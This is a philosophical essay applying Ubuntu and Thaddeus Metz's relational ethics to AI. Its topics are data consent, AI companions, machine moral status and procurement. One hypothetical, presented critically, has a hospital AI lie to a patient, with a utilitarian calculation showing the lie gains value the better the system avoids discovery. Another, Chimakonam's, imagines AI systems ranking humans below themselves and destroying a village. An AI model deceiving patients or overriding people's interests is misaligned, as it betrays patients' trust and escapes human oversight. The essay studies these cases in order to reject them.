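Edmund Terem Ugar, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, distrusts consent for other reasons. In *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction* (*Technology and Regulation*, 2024), he argues that companies often withhold some of what people would need to know. Their terms are so long and full of legal jargon that people agree to things they do not understand. Organisations then pass the data to third parties without asking again. Companies can get round privacy rules by removing names, but Ugar thinks this hides only the person's identity. He holds that data *represents*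 a person, so a company that trades in it treats the person as a commodity.

He is also dissatisfied with other critics of data colonialism, who urge people to resist having their data taken. People often have no control over this, he points out, especially when their own government is involved. He therefore places the main duties on the companies, and takes them from Thaddeus Metz's version of Ubuntu, on which people should identify with one another and act for one another's good. The duties are:

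- *Care*: a company must protect the interests of the people it collects data from before its own economic interests.
- *Beneficence*: it must work with those people to meet their needs, as they themselves define them.
- *Respect for dignity*: it must not reduce them to something it can calculate and sell. This duty governs the other two.

Ugar applies these duties to aid agencies. In 2018 Facebook set up a team called Data for Good, which worked with more than 30 non-profits and used its map data to find people in need during disasters. Ugar accepts that such work does good but worries that it also puts people's data at risk of exploitation. He argues that an agency must find out what a corporate partner intends to do with data about vulnerable people before handing it over. A consent rule would instead require a family waiting for food to read the terms and work this out for itself.

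Several of his complaints concern consent done badly, which companies could address by writing shorter terms and asking again before they pass data on. He also relies on consent himself when he objects to aid workers who photograph people or fly drones over them without their "explicit consent". His duties therefore seem best read as an addition to consent. He also claims that societies that stress communal interests could not realise individual rights to data protection. This is too strong, because South Africa's Constitutional Court has used ubuntu and individual rights in the same judgments.

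The overlap between people's data is a deeper problem because it would remain even if consent worked perfectly. Ugar does not make this argument, but it better supports his shift from consent to duties.

### One village, 200 signatures

In an invented case, a lender offers small loans through an app to the 1,000 adults in a village, in return for access to each customer's mobile-money history. After reading a short, honest notice in their own language, 200 accept. Their histories list everyone they have exchanged money with. The lender then builds a model that also scores the other 800 adults, based on how well the customers among their contacts repay.

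The lender needs only 200 customers because people in villages have many ties. Suppose each villager regularly exchanges money with 20 others, and the customers are scattered evenly through the village. Each contact then has a 20% chance of being a customer, and the chance that a non-customer has no customers among her 20 contacts is about 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or 1.2%. The lender can score all but nine or so of the 800 non-customers from their ties, and it gives those nine the village average.

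Thandi is one of the 800, and she has never missed a payment. Four of her contacts are customers, and three of them missed payments after the local sawmill closed. The model sets her score at the share of these four who paid on time, which is 25%. When she asks a shop in town for credit to buy a sewing machine, the shop buys her score from the lender and turns her down.

The lender passes an individual consent test, which requires that everyone who handed over data agreed to do so. All 200 people who handed over data agreed, and the other 800 handed over none, so the lender did not override anyone's refusal. Data protection law may be stricter than this test, because many statutes cover information about a person regardless of who supplied it.

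Applying a relational test means looking at how the lender's use of the data changes relationships, and whether the people in them had any say. The lender has given Thandi a reason to stop exchanging money with the three friends who lost their jobs, just when they most need her help, because doing so would improve her score. The 200 customers have damaged their neighbours' credit without knowing it. Thandi had no part in the decision, and she cannot answer for herself in the shop because the shopkeeper has only her score. She has lost some of her standing in the community, although nobody took any property or secret from her.

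The relational test forbids judging people by their ties only when they had no part in setting the terms and cannot dispute them. Village shopkeepers have long judged people by the company they keep, and the test does not forbid this. A shopkeeper who lives in the village knows that the sawmill closed. Thandi can argue with him, her friends can vouch for her, and if he treats her unfairly he will still have to face her at village gatherings. He may be prejudiced, though, and an algorithm might treat some people better than he would.

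The lender fails Ugar's duty of care because it put its income from selling scores ahead of the villagers' interests. Ugar frames his duties as owed to "data subjects", and Thandi supplied no data, but his reasoning can be extended to her. If data matters because it represents a person, then a score that represents Thandi to every shop in town matters too, no matter whose phone it came from.

The duties are also harder to enforce than a consent rule. A regulator can check for consent by asking to see 200 signatures, but any lender can claim to care whether or not it does. To apply the relational test, a regulator would need something to inspect, such as a record of a village meeting about the scoring or a working procedure for challenging a score.

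### Company, and the motive for replacing it

Thandi would have lost less if someone in the shop had been free to listen to her. Segun argues that businesses have an ongoing reason to do without such people. They usually adopt AI to cut costs, increase revenue or work more efficiently, and they measure the return in money. He thinks this motive endangers two values found in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan African ethics: communitarianism based on relationships and dignity based on personhood.

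Segun bases human dignity on the capacity to *commune*, or take part in a community with others, rather than on the Kantian capacity to reason and govern oneself. He counts anything that degrades the capacity to commune as a harm. He applies this to COMPAS, a program that assesses how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He argues that because the program relies on historical data, it gives courts no way to judge whether someone can relate well to others. He also argues that it threatens forgiveness, reconciliation and restitution, through which an offender might regain a place among other people.

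Segun finds a loss of voice in a case from Nigeria. In October 2020, people protesting against police abuses posted photographs and videos on Facebook as evidence. Facebook's moderation algorithms, created to deal with disinformation after the 2016 US presidential election, flagged the images as false and deleted them. Segun calls this an *absent value*, meaning that developers built a system without regard to where people would use it. For a time, the protesters lost their standing as witnesses. A defender of free speech would object just as strongly, so the case does not show that we need a relational theory to see the wrong.

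Segun makes a more distinctive claim about isolation, arguing that social media companies use AI to recommend content centred on the individual until users become addicted and detached from the real world. Companies value this "stickiness" because they can sell more advertising when people stay longer. This isolation harms users' relationships with their friends, and he says it puts friendship, solidarity and fellowship at risk.

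His evidence for this is weak. He cites a statement from the Huntsman Mental Health Institute in Utah that young adults who use social media are three times as likely to suffer from depression. This is an association, and it may arise because unhappy people turn to social media more. The statement also concerns social media in general, not recommendation algorithms, and people can be depressed without being isolated.

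The clash of motives is also less general than he suggests. A phone company earns more when people ring their relatives. A dating service may make money from introductions, though perhaps less from those that lead to lasting relationships. Profit threatens relationships mainly when a company gains from time people spend apart. Makers of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, fit that description better than most companies, because someone spending the evening with a neighbour isn't using the app.

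### Machines that stand in for care

Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems at the University of the Witwatersrand, asks what happens to care, obligation and community when machines mediate more of our relationships. In an essay for ITWeb, a South African technology news site, he grants that chatbots can usefully answer questions after hours and take repetitive work off overburdened employees, which matters in a country where institutions are short of capacity. He is concerned about settings that people experience as personal, such as care and emotional support, where a chatbot may sound compassionate but has no obligations and nothing at stake.

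A user can feel heard by an AI companion without having to listen in return. Naidoo argues that this may accustom people to one-sided interaction, which conflicts with the mutual recognition, shared vulnerability and accountability that ubuntu requires. The habit could then carry over to their relationships with other people. For example, a man used to such a companion may lose patience with a brother who interrupts him or needs a lift to the clinic.

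Naidoo calls a related danger *relational apartheid*. As organisations automate customer service and mental health support, people with money will still be able to reach a human being, while those with less will increasingly deal with machines. A widow with a pension problem might spend a morning typing to a chatbot while a wealthier client rings his adviser. On Naidoo's view, even if she got the right answer, she would still learn something about whether the organisation thinks she is worth a person's attention. This claim depends less on any psychological effect than his others do, because anyone can check which customers reach a person and how long they wait.

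*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022) also starts from ubuntu but makes a narrower argument. It holds that people become fully human through relationships that involve equality, reciprocity and solidarity, which they cannot experience with a robot. Treating robots as human is therefore morally concerning if robots crowd out human relationships. Someone who talks to a robot but still sees her friends as much as before has not lost any of those relationships, so the argument does not apply to her.

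Neither Segun's depression figure nor Naidoo's essay shows whether AI companions displace human company. A better test would randomly assign people to use a companion or not, and follow them for several months. Comparing the loneliness of users and non-users would not be enough, because lonely people have more reason to seek a companion. The study would also have to measure more than loneliness, as another invented case shows.

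A widower in Soweto who talks to a companion app every evening might feel better and report less loneliness in a survey. But he might also stop going to his burial society, a savings club whose members pay for one another's funerals and sit with the bereaved. The survey would not record the resulting losses. The other members would lose someone who used to put out the chairs and stay late with the family, and on Menkiti's view he would lose part of what made him a person. To test the Ubuntu claim, a study would therefore have to measure the help people give as well as the comfort they receive.

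The app might also help to restore a relationship instead, for example if the widower used it to rehearse a difficult call to his estranged daughter and then rang her. Naidoo accepts that AI could free people for more human contact, but doubts that this will happen if organisations mainly want to reduce staff.

The result also depends on what the machine replaces. Someone who uses a chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, in which case it displaces no existing relationship. Naidoo replies that simulated care is commercially attractive because real care is scarce. A health department with a chatbot may feel less pressure to hire nurses, so a service that helps callers now could make future callers less likely to reach a human being. Researchers could test this claim about budgets without settling what a person is.

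### Who speaks for the village?

If Thandi's neighbours have to decide together about the lender's model, someone has to speak for them, which raises a serious objection to relational accounts. Suppose the village council approves the scoring in return for a new borehole. One woman has fled a violent husband and does not want anyone to know who sends her money. A gay man fears that his payments would reveal his partner. A family that speaks a minority language has never had a seat on the council. Individual consent would at least let each of them refuse to share their own records, but under community control the council can share those records without their agreement.

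*Relational Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the argument that Ubuntu's collectivist basis conflicts with individual autonomy, but suggests extending a rule proposed for medical ethics to AI. Under this rule, breaching an ethical principle is justifiable if doing so is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships. The rule is dangerous if misused. The council could claim that tracing the woman would mend a marriage and so enhance communal relationships.

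Defenders can reply that, on a view of autonomy as relational, relationships matter partly because they give people the support and recognition to direct their own lives. A council that silences the woman destroys the capacity that made community worth protecting, so it cannot justify itself by appealing to community. Tiribelli reports that relational scholars look for sources of oppression in the social contexts in which people live, and nothing exempts marriages and village councils from this scrutiny. Segun likewise denies that a relational ethics leaves individuals without rights. If dignity lies in the capacity to commune, degrading someone's capacity wrongs that person whatever the net benefits, which would rule out the council's argument about the marriage.

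Individual consent also left people without a say in the original case. The 200 customers in effect decided for the other 800, and no one had to hold a meeting or hear an objection.

The reply still needs institutions to make it effective. The woman needs a right to keep her records out of the scheme whatever the council decides, and a way to appeal outside the village. The lender must also not lower her score for refusing. These are individual rights, and they bring the relational view closer to Gyekye's moderate communitarianism than to Menkiti's view. That concession seems worthwhile, although it means relational autonomy adds to liberal protections more than it replaces them.

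Relational autonomy itself also carries a risk. If oppression can distort people's choices, the council may say that the woman's refusal is not really her own, or that she has picked up foreign, individualistic ideas. The theory does not automatically prevent this, so its defenders have to add that evidence of a distorted choice justifies offering someone more options and support, but never overriding a refusal to be exposed.

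A person's refusal can then be enough where her agreement is not. A villager can keep her own records out of the lender's model by refusing, but her agreement does not entitle the lender to score her neighbours. Similarly, the woman with the family tree may keep her own entry off the ancestry site even if all her cousins want it there, but she needs their agreement before she uploads theirs.

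## Metz's relational principle and the moral standing of AI systems

Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher at the University of Pretoria, has developed a version of Ubuntu that judges an act by whether it respects those who are *able* to live in harmony with others, rather than by how much harmony it produces. Ugar drew on this version for the duties he assigns to data companies. If morality required people to bring about as much harmony as they can, a village council that wanted to trace a woman who fled her husband could begin to justify the search by claiming that finding her would mend a marriage. Under Metz's principle, the council can't use that justification.

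### Identity and solidarity

Metz calls the relationship at the centre of his theory communal, harmonious or friendly, and means much the same by all three words. In a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), he divides it into two parts, each of which combines an attitude with a way of acting. People *identify* with others when they enjoy a sense of togetherness with them and cooperate, voluntarily and in a trustworthy way, to support their goals. They show *solidarity* when they go to some trouble to meet others' needs, out of sympathy and for the others' own sake.

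Someone can have one part without the other. Members of a football team may feel like a "we" and play together, yet hardly notice when one of them loses his job. A woman who sends money to flood victims she will never meet shows solidarity but shares no project with them. Metz thinks the combination explains what is appealing about several long-standing African practices, such as extended families, harvests where neighbours work together, and discussions that last until everyone agrees. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his ideas adds reconciliation after a crime, as in South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

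According to the principle in Metz's 2022 book, people act rightly when they respect others for their "capacity to be a party to harmonious ways of relating", and wrongly when they fail to (quoted in Mofolo, *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*).

Metz's principle requires respect for each person's capacity for communal relationship, even when violating it would produce more harmony. Metz learned from Desmond Tutu, who called social harmony the greatest good, a remark that could be read as an instruction to produce as much harmony as possible. Suppose a feud over a stolen bull has divided a village of 60 households, and nobody will ever find the thief. The headman could blame a herdsman who arrived last year and has no relatives there. The villagers would unite in driving him out, restoring their ties with each other while he lost all of his. Someone who wanted to maximise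 harmony would have to blame him. Under Metz's principle, the headman may not do this, because the herdsman is as capable of communal relationship as anyone else in the village, and blaming him would treat that capacity as worthless.

However, the principle is less definite than a rule of maximising, because Metz has to judge what respect requires when people can't help everybody, whereas a maximiser can in theory add up the results.

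### Four arguments against machines that maximise utility

In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility*, a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz applies African ethics to automated systems. He argues against utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever they can expect to produce the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone in the long run. "Good" usually means pleasure or satisfied preferences. Metz understands why this view attracts programmers. It seems rational to do as much good as possible, utilitarians count everyone's interests equally, and an engineer can imagine putting the quantities into code.

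Metz treats AI systems as tools. If a self-driving car fails to stop for pedestrians, he blames whoever made it, or whoever let it onto the street when they knew or should have known how it would behave, and not the car itself. He therefore asks what human designers may build. To answer this, he relies on four moral judgments that he considers common in sub-Saharan ethics and plausible elsewhere, rather than on his own principle. A reader who rejects his theory of identity and solidarity could still accept these judgments.

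Metz begins with human dignity, which African thinkers have usually based on a vital force that comes from God or on membership of a community. He thinks that on either basis, nobody may treat people merely as a means to a greater good. For example, a self-driving car carrying two critically injured passengers might be able to reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A car that minimised deaths would run him over, which Metz thinks would violate his right to life.

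Metz also accepts that a car about to hit two pedestrians should apparently swerve and hit one instead. Many people would agree about both cases, but a right to life alone does not explain the difference between them, since the person the car swerves into has the same right. A designer might say that the swerving car redirects an existing danger, while the car racing to the hospital creates a new one. Metz does not supply such a rule, which engineers would need before they could write the code.

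Metz's argument from group rights concerns smart weapons. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including a right to resist domination. Metz imagines powers outside Africa enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for foreign economies. If enough foreigners benefit, their gains could outweigh the harm to the enslaved people, and a weapon programmed to follow utilitarianism would help the enslavers. Metz thinks a smart weapon should help the people who rise up, however many foreigners benefit.

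Metz is surely right about slavery, but individual rights would also explain his verdict, because every enslaved miner has a complaint of her own. He says he need not settle whether group rights reduce to individual ones. That is fair if he only wants to refute utilitarians, but it leaves open whether a people can claim anything beyond what its members can claim. A better test would be a case in which nobody violates an individual's rights, such as that of a people that gradually stops speaking its own language because a translation app is so convenient.

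Many African ethicists also believe that people should help their relatives, or others with whom they have long shared a life, before they help strangers. Metz infers that a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor. A utilitarian robot might save the visitor if she were younger and healthier. Similarly, he says that a doctor who has set a robot to nurse a long-standing patient should not let it abandon that patient whenever another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs.

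"Family first" cannot be a rule for all machines, though. A fire chief who set the city's rescue robot to save his own mother first would be corrupt, and Metz calls it patently unjust for people in power to spend public resources on their families. The rule seems to fit machines that act for a particular person, such as a household robot. It is harder to apply to a nursing robot in a public hospital, which acts partly for the doctor and partly for everyone on the ward.

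The argument from self-sacrifice is the most surprising, because utilitarians are known for demanding a great deal. Suppose a mother and her son are both hungry, and she would benefit slightly more from the only portion of food. A strict utilitarian must tell her to eat it, but Metz thinks she may give it to her son. Likewise, a parent may set a care robot to rescue a sickly child first, and a military officer may have a weapons system count his own life for less than the lives of two other soldiers, even if the world would be marginally worse off. Only the person who bears the loss has this permission, so it does not cover a carmaker that programs every car to kill its driver and spare pedestrians.

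Only part of this case is distinctively African. Metz points out that Kantians also believe in dignity and let people give up their happiness for others, though he thinks they may find group rights and family obligations harder to explain. He also sets aside rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would do the most good if everyone adopted them. Those rules might well include one against running over pedestrians on the way to hospital.

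### A lie that does more good

Metz's principle also applies to machines that deceive people, though none of his examples involves one. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations and message patients. Mrs Dube is booked for a hip replacement on Tuesday, and the rules let her keep her slot. In the same time, surgeons could remove cataracts from two other patients. Her operation would add 10 units of welfare and each cataract operation 7, so moving her would raise the total from 10 to 14. The system can leave her slot alone, ask her to give it up, or falsely tell her that the surgeon is ill.

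Suppose there is a 50% chance that she agrees if the system asks. Asking then has an expected value of 12, halfway between 10 and 14. The lie is worth 14 minus the expected loss from discovery. If the truth came out, patients would stop trusting the hospital's messages and miss treatment, a loss of 100 units. The two options are therefore equal at a 2% chance of discovery. At 1%, the lie is worth 13, so a utilitarian system should tell it. At 3%, the lie is worth 11, so the system should ask.

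Utilitarians often reply to such cases that lying does more harm than good in the long run. In this hospital, that is true only if the system's lies are likely enough to be discovered, so the utilitarian case for lying gets stronger as the system gets better at avoiding discovery.

On Metz's principle, the chance that the lie will be discovered makes no difference. To identify with Mrs Dube, the hospital's staff would have to cooperate with her on voluntary and trustworthy terms, and they can't do that through a system that lies to her. They also deny her a chance to show solidarity, since she might have given up the slot for the two other patients if the system had asked. Respect for the cataract patients gives the hospital a reason to ask her or to look for another operating theatre, but not to trick her. Someone who wanted to maximise harmony might well approve of the lie, since two families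 would be grateful and Mrs Dube would have no grudge.

The case is harder if the lie would save two lives and cause Mrs Dube a few months of pain. In his chapter in Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz says that people should uphold a human right even if breaking it would do "marginally" more good. This leaves open what they should do if breaking it would do vastly more good.

### Who has moral status

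Metz would blame the people who built or used the hospital's system, and he would not ask whether they had wronged the system by making it lie. This assumes the system itself doesn't count morally, which can be checked against his account of moral status.

A being has moral status, in Metz's sense, if people owe it duties for its own sake. Nobody owes anything to a pen, although someone who snaps it may wrong its owner. Metz holds that beings have moral status because of their capacity for communal relationship, which they can have as subjects or as objects. A *subject* can identify with others and show them solidarity. An *object* is something human beings could identify with and show solidarity to. The relationship need not exist. A whale that no human ever meets has moral status, because people could in principle support its ends and improve its life for its own sake.

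| Being | Can it be a subject? | Can it be an object? | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human adult | Yes | Yes | Full, with dignity |
| Human being who lacks the capacity to relate to others as a subject | No | Yes, more than any animal | Partial, but above animals |
| Elephant, dog or mouse | No | Yes | Partial |
| Rock, shrub or mosquito | No | No | None |

Metz draws two rules from this ranking. People may not sacrifice an animal's urgent interests for their own trivial ones, so it is wrong to kill animals just for the taste of their meat. But if urgent interests conflict, the being with higher status takes priority, so someone may shoot a pig if that is the only way to feed a person.

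Metz ranks severely incapacitated human beings above animals, which is controversial. He argues that people are more able to commune with these human beings than with animals, partly because they do so more often and more intensely. But what people do is weak evidence of what they could do if they tried. Some animals also cooperate with people. In parts of Africa, wild honeyguide birds lead honey hunters to bees' nests and eat the leftover wax. Metz accepts that chimpanzees and gorillas may turn out to have full status if they can act robustly for others' sake. Because his criterion is capacity rather than species, it makes sense to ask whether a machine could meet it.

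The philosopher Motsamai Molefe tested the theory with Martians who could live in community with each other but could not interact with humans. Metz replies that humans would owe them nothing, because humans could neither help nor harm them, although the Martians might still have great value. He adds that his theory covers only the duties of human agents. He leaves open what Martians would owe anyone, because words such as "wrong" might refer to something else when beings with a different biology and history use them. The same restriction would apply to artificial agents, so Metz's theory could imply that people owe something to an AI system without settling what the system owes them.

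### Could a machine be a subject or an object?

A lonely man who talks to a present-day chatbot every evening can support its goals only if it has some, and he can improve its life only if things can go well or badly for it. A developer might say that training has given the chatbot goals of a sort, but there is much less reason to think that it has a quality of life. If it has none, the man can't show it solidarity, however fond of it he is, and it has no higher moral status than a pen.

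One of Metz's suggestions about dead bodies would make it easier for the chatbot to qualify for moral status. Molefe had objected that the theory gives dead bodies no moral status. Metz isn't sure they have any, but suggests that people might commune with a corpse in a thin sense, by thinking of it as part of a "we". If that were enough, the chatbot would qualify too, and so would a fishing boat that its crew had named and loved. This seems a good reason to prefer his other suggestion, that a dead body might have some status because it *recently* had the full capacity.

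Being a subject is harder, because a subject must feel togetherness and sympathy as well as behave helpfully. Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, asks whether a far more advanced machine could do so. He distinguishes personhood as a threshold for rights, which is his concern, from personhood as moral excellence, which Menkiti thought people could fail to achieve. He rejects the view that only biological humans can cross the threshold. He argues that this view would give an infant born without a brain the same status as a functionally normal human being, and leave no way to explain why letting the latter die would be worse.

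Wareham imagines a machine that seems in every way to care about people, and asks whether they should believe that it does. He does not claim that there will be AI persons. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a computer might only simulate understanding. Wareham replies in part with Mark Bedau's argument that an unthinking machine could pass for human only if it stored more pieces of information than there are elementary particles in the universe. Wareham infers that a machine that consistently seems to care is probably not faking.

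Language models have weakened this inference. They can hold conversations that people mistake for human ones by generating new text from learned patterns. Bedau's point rules out a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table, but a machine could work in some other way and still feel nothing.

Wareham's other argument compares the harm done by two kinds of mistake. He thinks denying equal status to slaves, women and racial groups was far worse than giving cats extremely high status, as the ancient Egyptians did. So, other things being equal, people should recognise a machine that appears to be a subject. This is persuasive when recognition requires little sacrifice, but other things are not always equal. Suppose that, during a blackout, a hospital's generator can power either six ventilators or a server running 500 copies of a companion system. If the staff wrongly treat the copies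 as persons, they may let six patients die to protect machines that feel nothing.

Wareham argues that people could also treat such machines as *objects* of communal relationship. Viewers sympathise with the robots in *Chappie* and *Westworld*, and some people treat real robots as companions. The fictional examples are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a human actor plays Maeve in *Westworld* and the script makes it clear that she suffers. The real attachments are better evidence, but if moral status depended on how easily people identify with something, a company could raise its product's status by giving it large eyes and a warm voice. Metz can answer that moral status depends on how far people could identify with something given its nature and full information about it, including why the company chose those eyes.

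Other relational writers put more weight on a robot's social qualities. Nancy Jecker and her co-authors apply ubuntu to Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, and conclude that her relational qualities and pro-social virtues give her moral standing. But Klara narrates the novel, so readers know she has a point of view, which people do not know about a real robot. Mark Coeckelbergh's *The Ubuntu Robot* focuses more on how robots relate to a culture and its way of life. A robot could be important to a community's life without being a member of the community, as a village well is.

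### When the machine ranks people

AI systems might also judge the moral standing of humans. In *The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism*, Chimakonam (2024) imagines AI systems that reason about morality better than humans do. Chimakonam fears that, because humans sometimes choose wrongly, these systems would regard all humans as people regard babies and animals, as moral *patients* to be protected but not held responsible. The systems might accept a minimal duty to safeguard human well-being, but set it aside when it conflicted with their own interests. They could then wipe out a village as industrialists clear a forest, despite protests from a few sympathetic machines.

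Metz's ranking helps explain this danger. If machines adopted his rule for urgent interests and put themselves at the top, people would be in the position of the pig. Metz could reply that any being that can be both subject and object has the highest status, and that people don't lose this capacity when a more intelligent being appears. But he also says that a being has greater moral status the more it is capable of communing, and a system that could attend to a million people at once might seem more capable of this than any human. The theory therefore protects people only if capacity beyond the threshold for full status doesn't raise a being's status further.

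Chimakonam also worries about people who become more like machines. *Transhumanists* want to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits, and some philosophers hope to use it to improve people's morals. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder or another grave wrong, but does not interfere with minor lies. They think people would keep nearly all their freedom, but Chimakonam thinks people would become "moral zombies", not responsible for actions they could not avoid. On her reading of Menkiti, people become persons partly by deciding whether to comply with social norms, and the machine would cut this process short.

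Someone who wanted as much harmony as possible would have a strong reason to switch on the God Machine. Chimakonam is right to resist this, but she overstates what people would lose. A man whom the machine would stop from committing murder could still choose whether to visit his sick aunt, and people become generous or reliable mostly through choices like that. She also says that many ethicists would prefer a world with hideous evils to one without responsibility, but the victims of those evils might disagree. A more convincing objection is that the machine alters people's intentions without their knowledge. It gets good behaviour out of them without asking, as the hospital's system got the slot out of Mrs Dube.

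### A tool or a member

Suppose a care home wants to delete a companion system that has talked to its residents for three years, because a newer one would slightly reduce the electricity bill. If the system has no moral status, the managers need only consider the people affected, and may owe the residents some warning. If it has partial status and an urgent interest in continuing to exist, it would be wrong to delete it for such a small saving, though the managers could do so to pay for a resident's vital medicine. If it has full status, they would need a reason that could justify ending a person's life. They would also have to work out what its urgent interests are, since deleting a system they can restore from a backup may not be much like killing it.

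The answer also affects how people may control the system. They may inspect, retrain or switch off a tool whenever they like, provided they wrong no one else. If the system were a member of the community, they would owe it a justification for doing these things. Often they would have one, because communities also restrain dangerous human members. If the companion began to change residents' medication, staff could shut it down at once, even if it were a person. But they might then owe it a hearing and perhaps a way to regain their trust.

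An AI system that was a member of the community would have duties as well as claims, although Metz's theory does not specify what those duties would be. While the system is a tool, the blame for what it does falls on human beings. If it could be held responsible for its actions, the company that built it might try to shift some of the blame to it. The company would gain most by treating the system as a tool in ordinary use and as a responsible agent when something went wrong, but a court could reasonably refuse to allow both.

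Wareham adds that people would have responsibilities before any such system existed. He compares the moral concerns about creating AI persons to those about creating human persons, and asks researchers to consider how they would welcome these newcomers into the community. He suggests that doing so may be a condition of our own personhood, in the sense of moral excellence.

### A theory without ancestors or God

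Metz's theory leaves out the ancestors, spirits and God that many Africans include in their moral world. Mofolo sets out the objection that this makes the theory less African. In many African societies, morality and religion belong to a single worldview, in which ancestors guide and protect the living and diviners interpret sickness and misfortune. According to the objection, a theory without these beliefs only appears African, because Metz has judged African ideas by standards from elsewhere.

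Metz replies that he wants a theory that people from many backgrounds could accept, and that claims about invisible agents are hard to support with evidence. By "African" he means ideas that have long been prominent south of the Sahara, even if some Africans reject them and some people elsewhere share them. He also finds it ironic that critics demand an "authentic" African ethic, because he thinks authenticity is more of a European value. Mofolo partly accepts the objection but concludes that the theory remains authentic because it keeps relationality, the essential element of African ethics.

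This answers the charge of inauthenticity fairly well, but Flikschuh (2025) argues in *How not to ground an African moral theory* that Metz does metaphysics himself when he derives people's moral status from properties that confer value. She asks whether he rejects only *African* metaphysics. The question is fair, since nobody can observe dignity any more than they can observe an ancestor. Metz can reply that belief in dignity is more widespread, which matters if he is looking for common ground, but the number of people who believe something is not evidence that it is true.

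The omission also affects what the theory implies about machines. On one traditional view, which Metz describes in Tosam and Masitera's collection, God's energy runs through everything. Minerals have the least of it, and humans have the most of any visible being. Someone who holds this view could rank a computer near the bottom, with other things made of metal and stone, even if it speaks kindly to people. But some African philosophers also connect the quality of this energy with intelligence and will, which might place an advanced machine higher. A community that counts its ancestors as members already has members without bodies, so it has less reason to require that a new member have a biological one. However, those ancestors once lived among their relatives, and an AI system has never had such a life.

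## Whether Ubuntu changes decisions about AI

Officials who buy or regulate AI systems have to decide whether to approve a system, and on what conditions. In doing so, they rarely have to settle whether ancestors exist or what dignity is based on. Ubuntu changes their decision if someone who takes it seriously would approve different systems, or attach different conditions, than someone who uses only the familiar principles of fairness, privacy and accountability.

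### Inclusion and bargaining power

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, are mainly concerned with who writes the rules for AI. They argue that AI may repeat the pattern of earlier industrial revolutions, which used African resources and left Africans out of the benefits. Congolese cobalt goes into computer hardware and African data trains algorithms, but Africans have little influence over either industry. They also distinguish three groups whom AI serves badly. The *uncounted* appear in no database, and the *unaccounted* appear only in part. The *discounted* are in the databases, but have too little money to interest the companies or governments that might serve them. More data would not help the discounted, so inclusion requires more than larger datasets.

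Gwagwa and his co-authors want to keep the principles on which most AI ethics codes agree, and think Ubuntu can help people carry them out in places the drafters did not have in mind. They want African governments to define their own values clearly enough to base regulation on them, and international bodies to ask Africans how and on what terms they wish to be included. They also want these bodies to explain, when they promise justice, how historically marginalised populations will get a share of the benefits.

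The paper claims that Ubuntu supplies virtues, procedures and desired outcomes, but it gives communitarianism as its example of all three. That leaves a developer with no steps to follow, because the word doesn't specify whom to consult or what to do if those people object.

Much of the argument also supports African participation whether or not anyone accepts Ubuntu. A Ghanaian delegate who rejects Ubuntu has as good a claim to take part as one who admires it. Gwagwa and colleagues grant that relational ethics is not unique to Africa, and they choose Ubuntu partly for the symbolic value of relying on an idea from the world's poorest region. They are less convincing when they blame a divisive neoliberal agenda for the insistence that Africa is not homogeneous, because regulators in Cairo and Maseru do work in different moral traditions, even if pointing this out serves such an agenda.

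Mpho Primus, a computational linguist at the University of Johannesburg, gives officials more to do. In *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, Primus (2026) notes that most AI systems used in Africa come from elsewhere, so African governments have to bargain with foreign suppliers. She describes a framework for doing this and a companion "Ubuntu AI Scorecard", both still forthcoming in February 2026. Officials would use the scorecard to judge a project, partnership or purchase on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance and socio-economic impact, as well as on price and technical quality. They might refuse a cheap platform because its vendor trains no local staff, or require the training in the contract. In a talk reported in *Africa must build its own AI future* (Khosa, 2026), Primus also called for enforcing local governance standards on any partner that wants to do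 business on the continent.

The scorecard could change which product a government buys. Suppose a health ministry has two bids for software that reads chest X-rays. A foreign company's product is cheaper and slightly more accurate, but a regional consortium would train 20 local engineers and keep the images in the country. The consortium might do better on the scorecard. However, Primus's article contains no weights or pass mark, so it doesn't settle how much accuracy the ministry may give up for these benefits, and less accurate software could miss more cases of tuberculosis.

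Ubuntu's contribution to the choice is less clear. The scorecard mostly concerns the relationship between a country and its suppliers, and an economist who cared only about industrial development could use it unchanged. A local firm could sell a city a camera network, train the city's engineers and store all the footage in the country. The network would score well on ownership, skills and data sovereignty even though it recorded where every resident goes. Officials might catch the problem under the governance criterion, depending on how they apply it. A scorecard based on Ubuntu should also assess how a system affects relationships among the people who live with it.

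### Beyond a buzzword

Anye Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, has complained that many writers on AI invoke Ubuntu without applying it. He wrote "Beyond a buzzword", the essay on data and consent that first appeared on the blog Afrika Techno Policy in July 2025 and that the University of Cape Town reproduced that September.

Nyamnjoh describes a pattern in which a writer lists problems such as bias, dependency and data colonialism, introduces Ubuntu as a counterpoint to individualism, praises care, solidarity and harmony, and stops. The writer doesn't say which institutions should change, or what Ubuntu would recommend that fairness or responsibility would not. Nyamnjoh names no examples, so readers cannot check how common the pattern is, but the passage on communitarianism by Gwagwa and his co-authors comes close to it. In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, the abstract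 of a seminar he gave to philosophers, Nyamnjoh also worries that invoking Ubuntu may give AI ethics some African legitimacy while remaining a token gesture. He would rather use Ubuntu to shift power.

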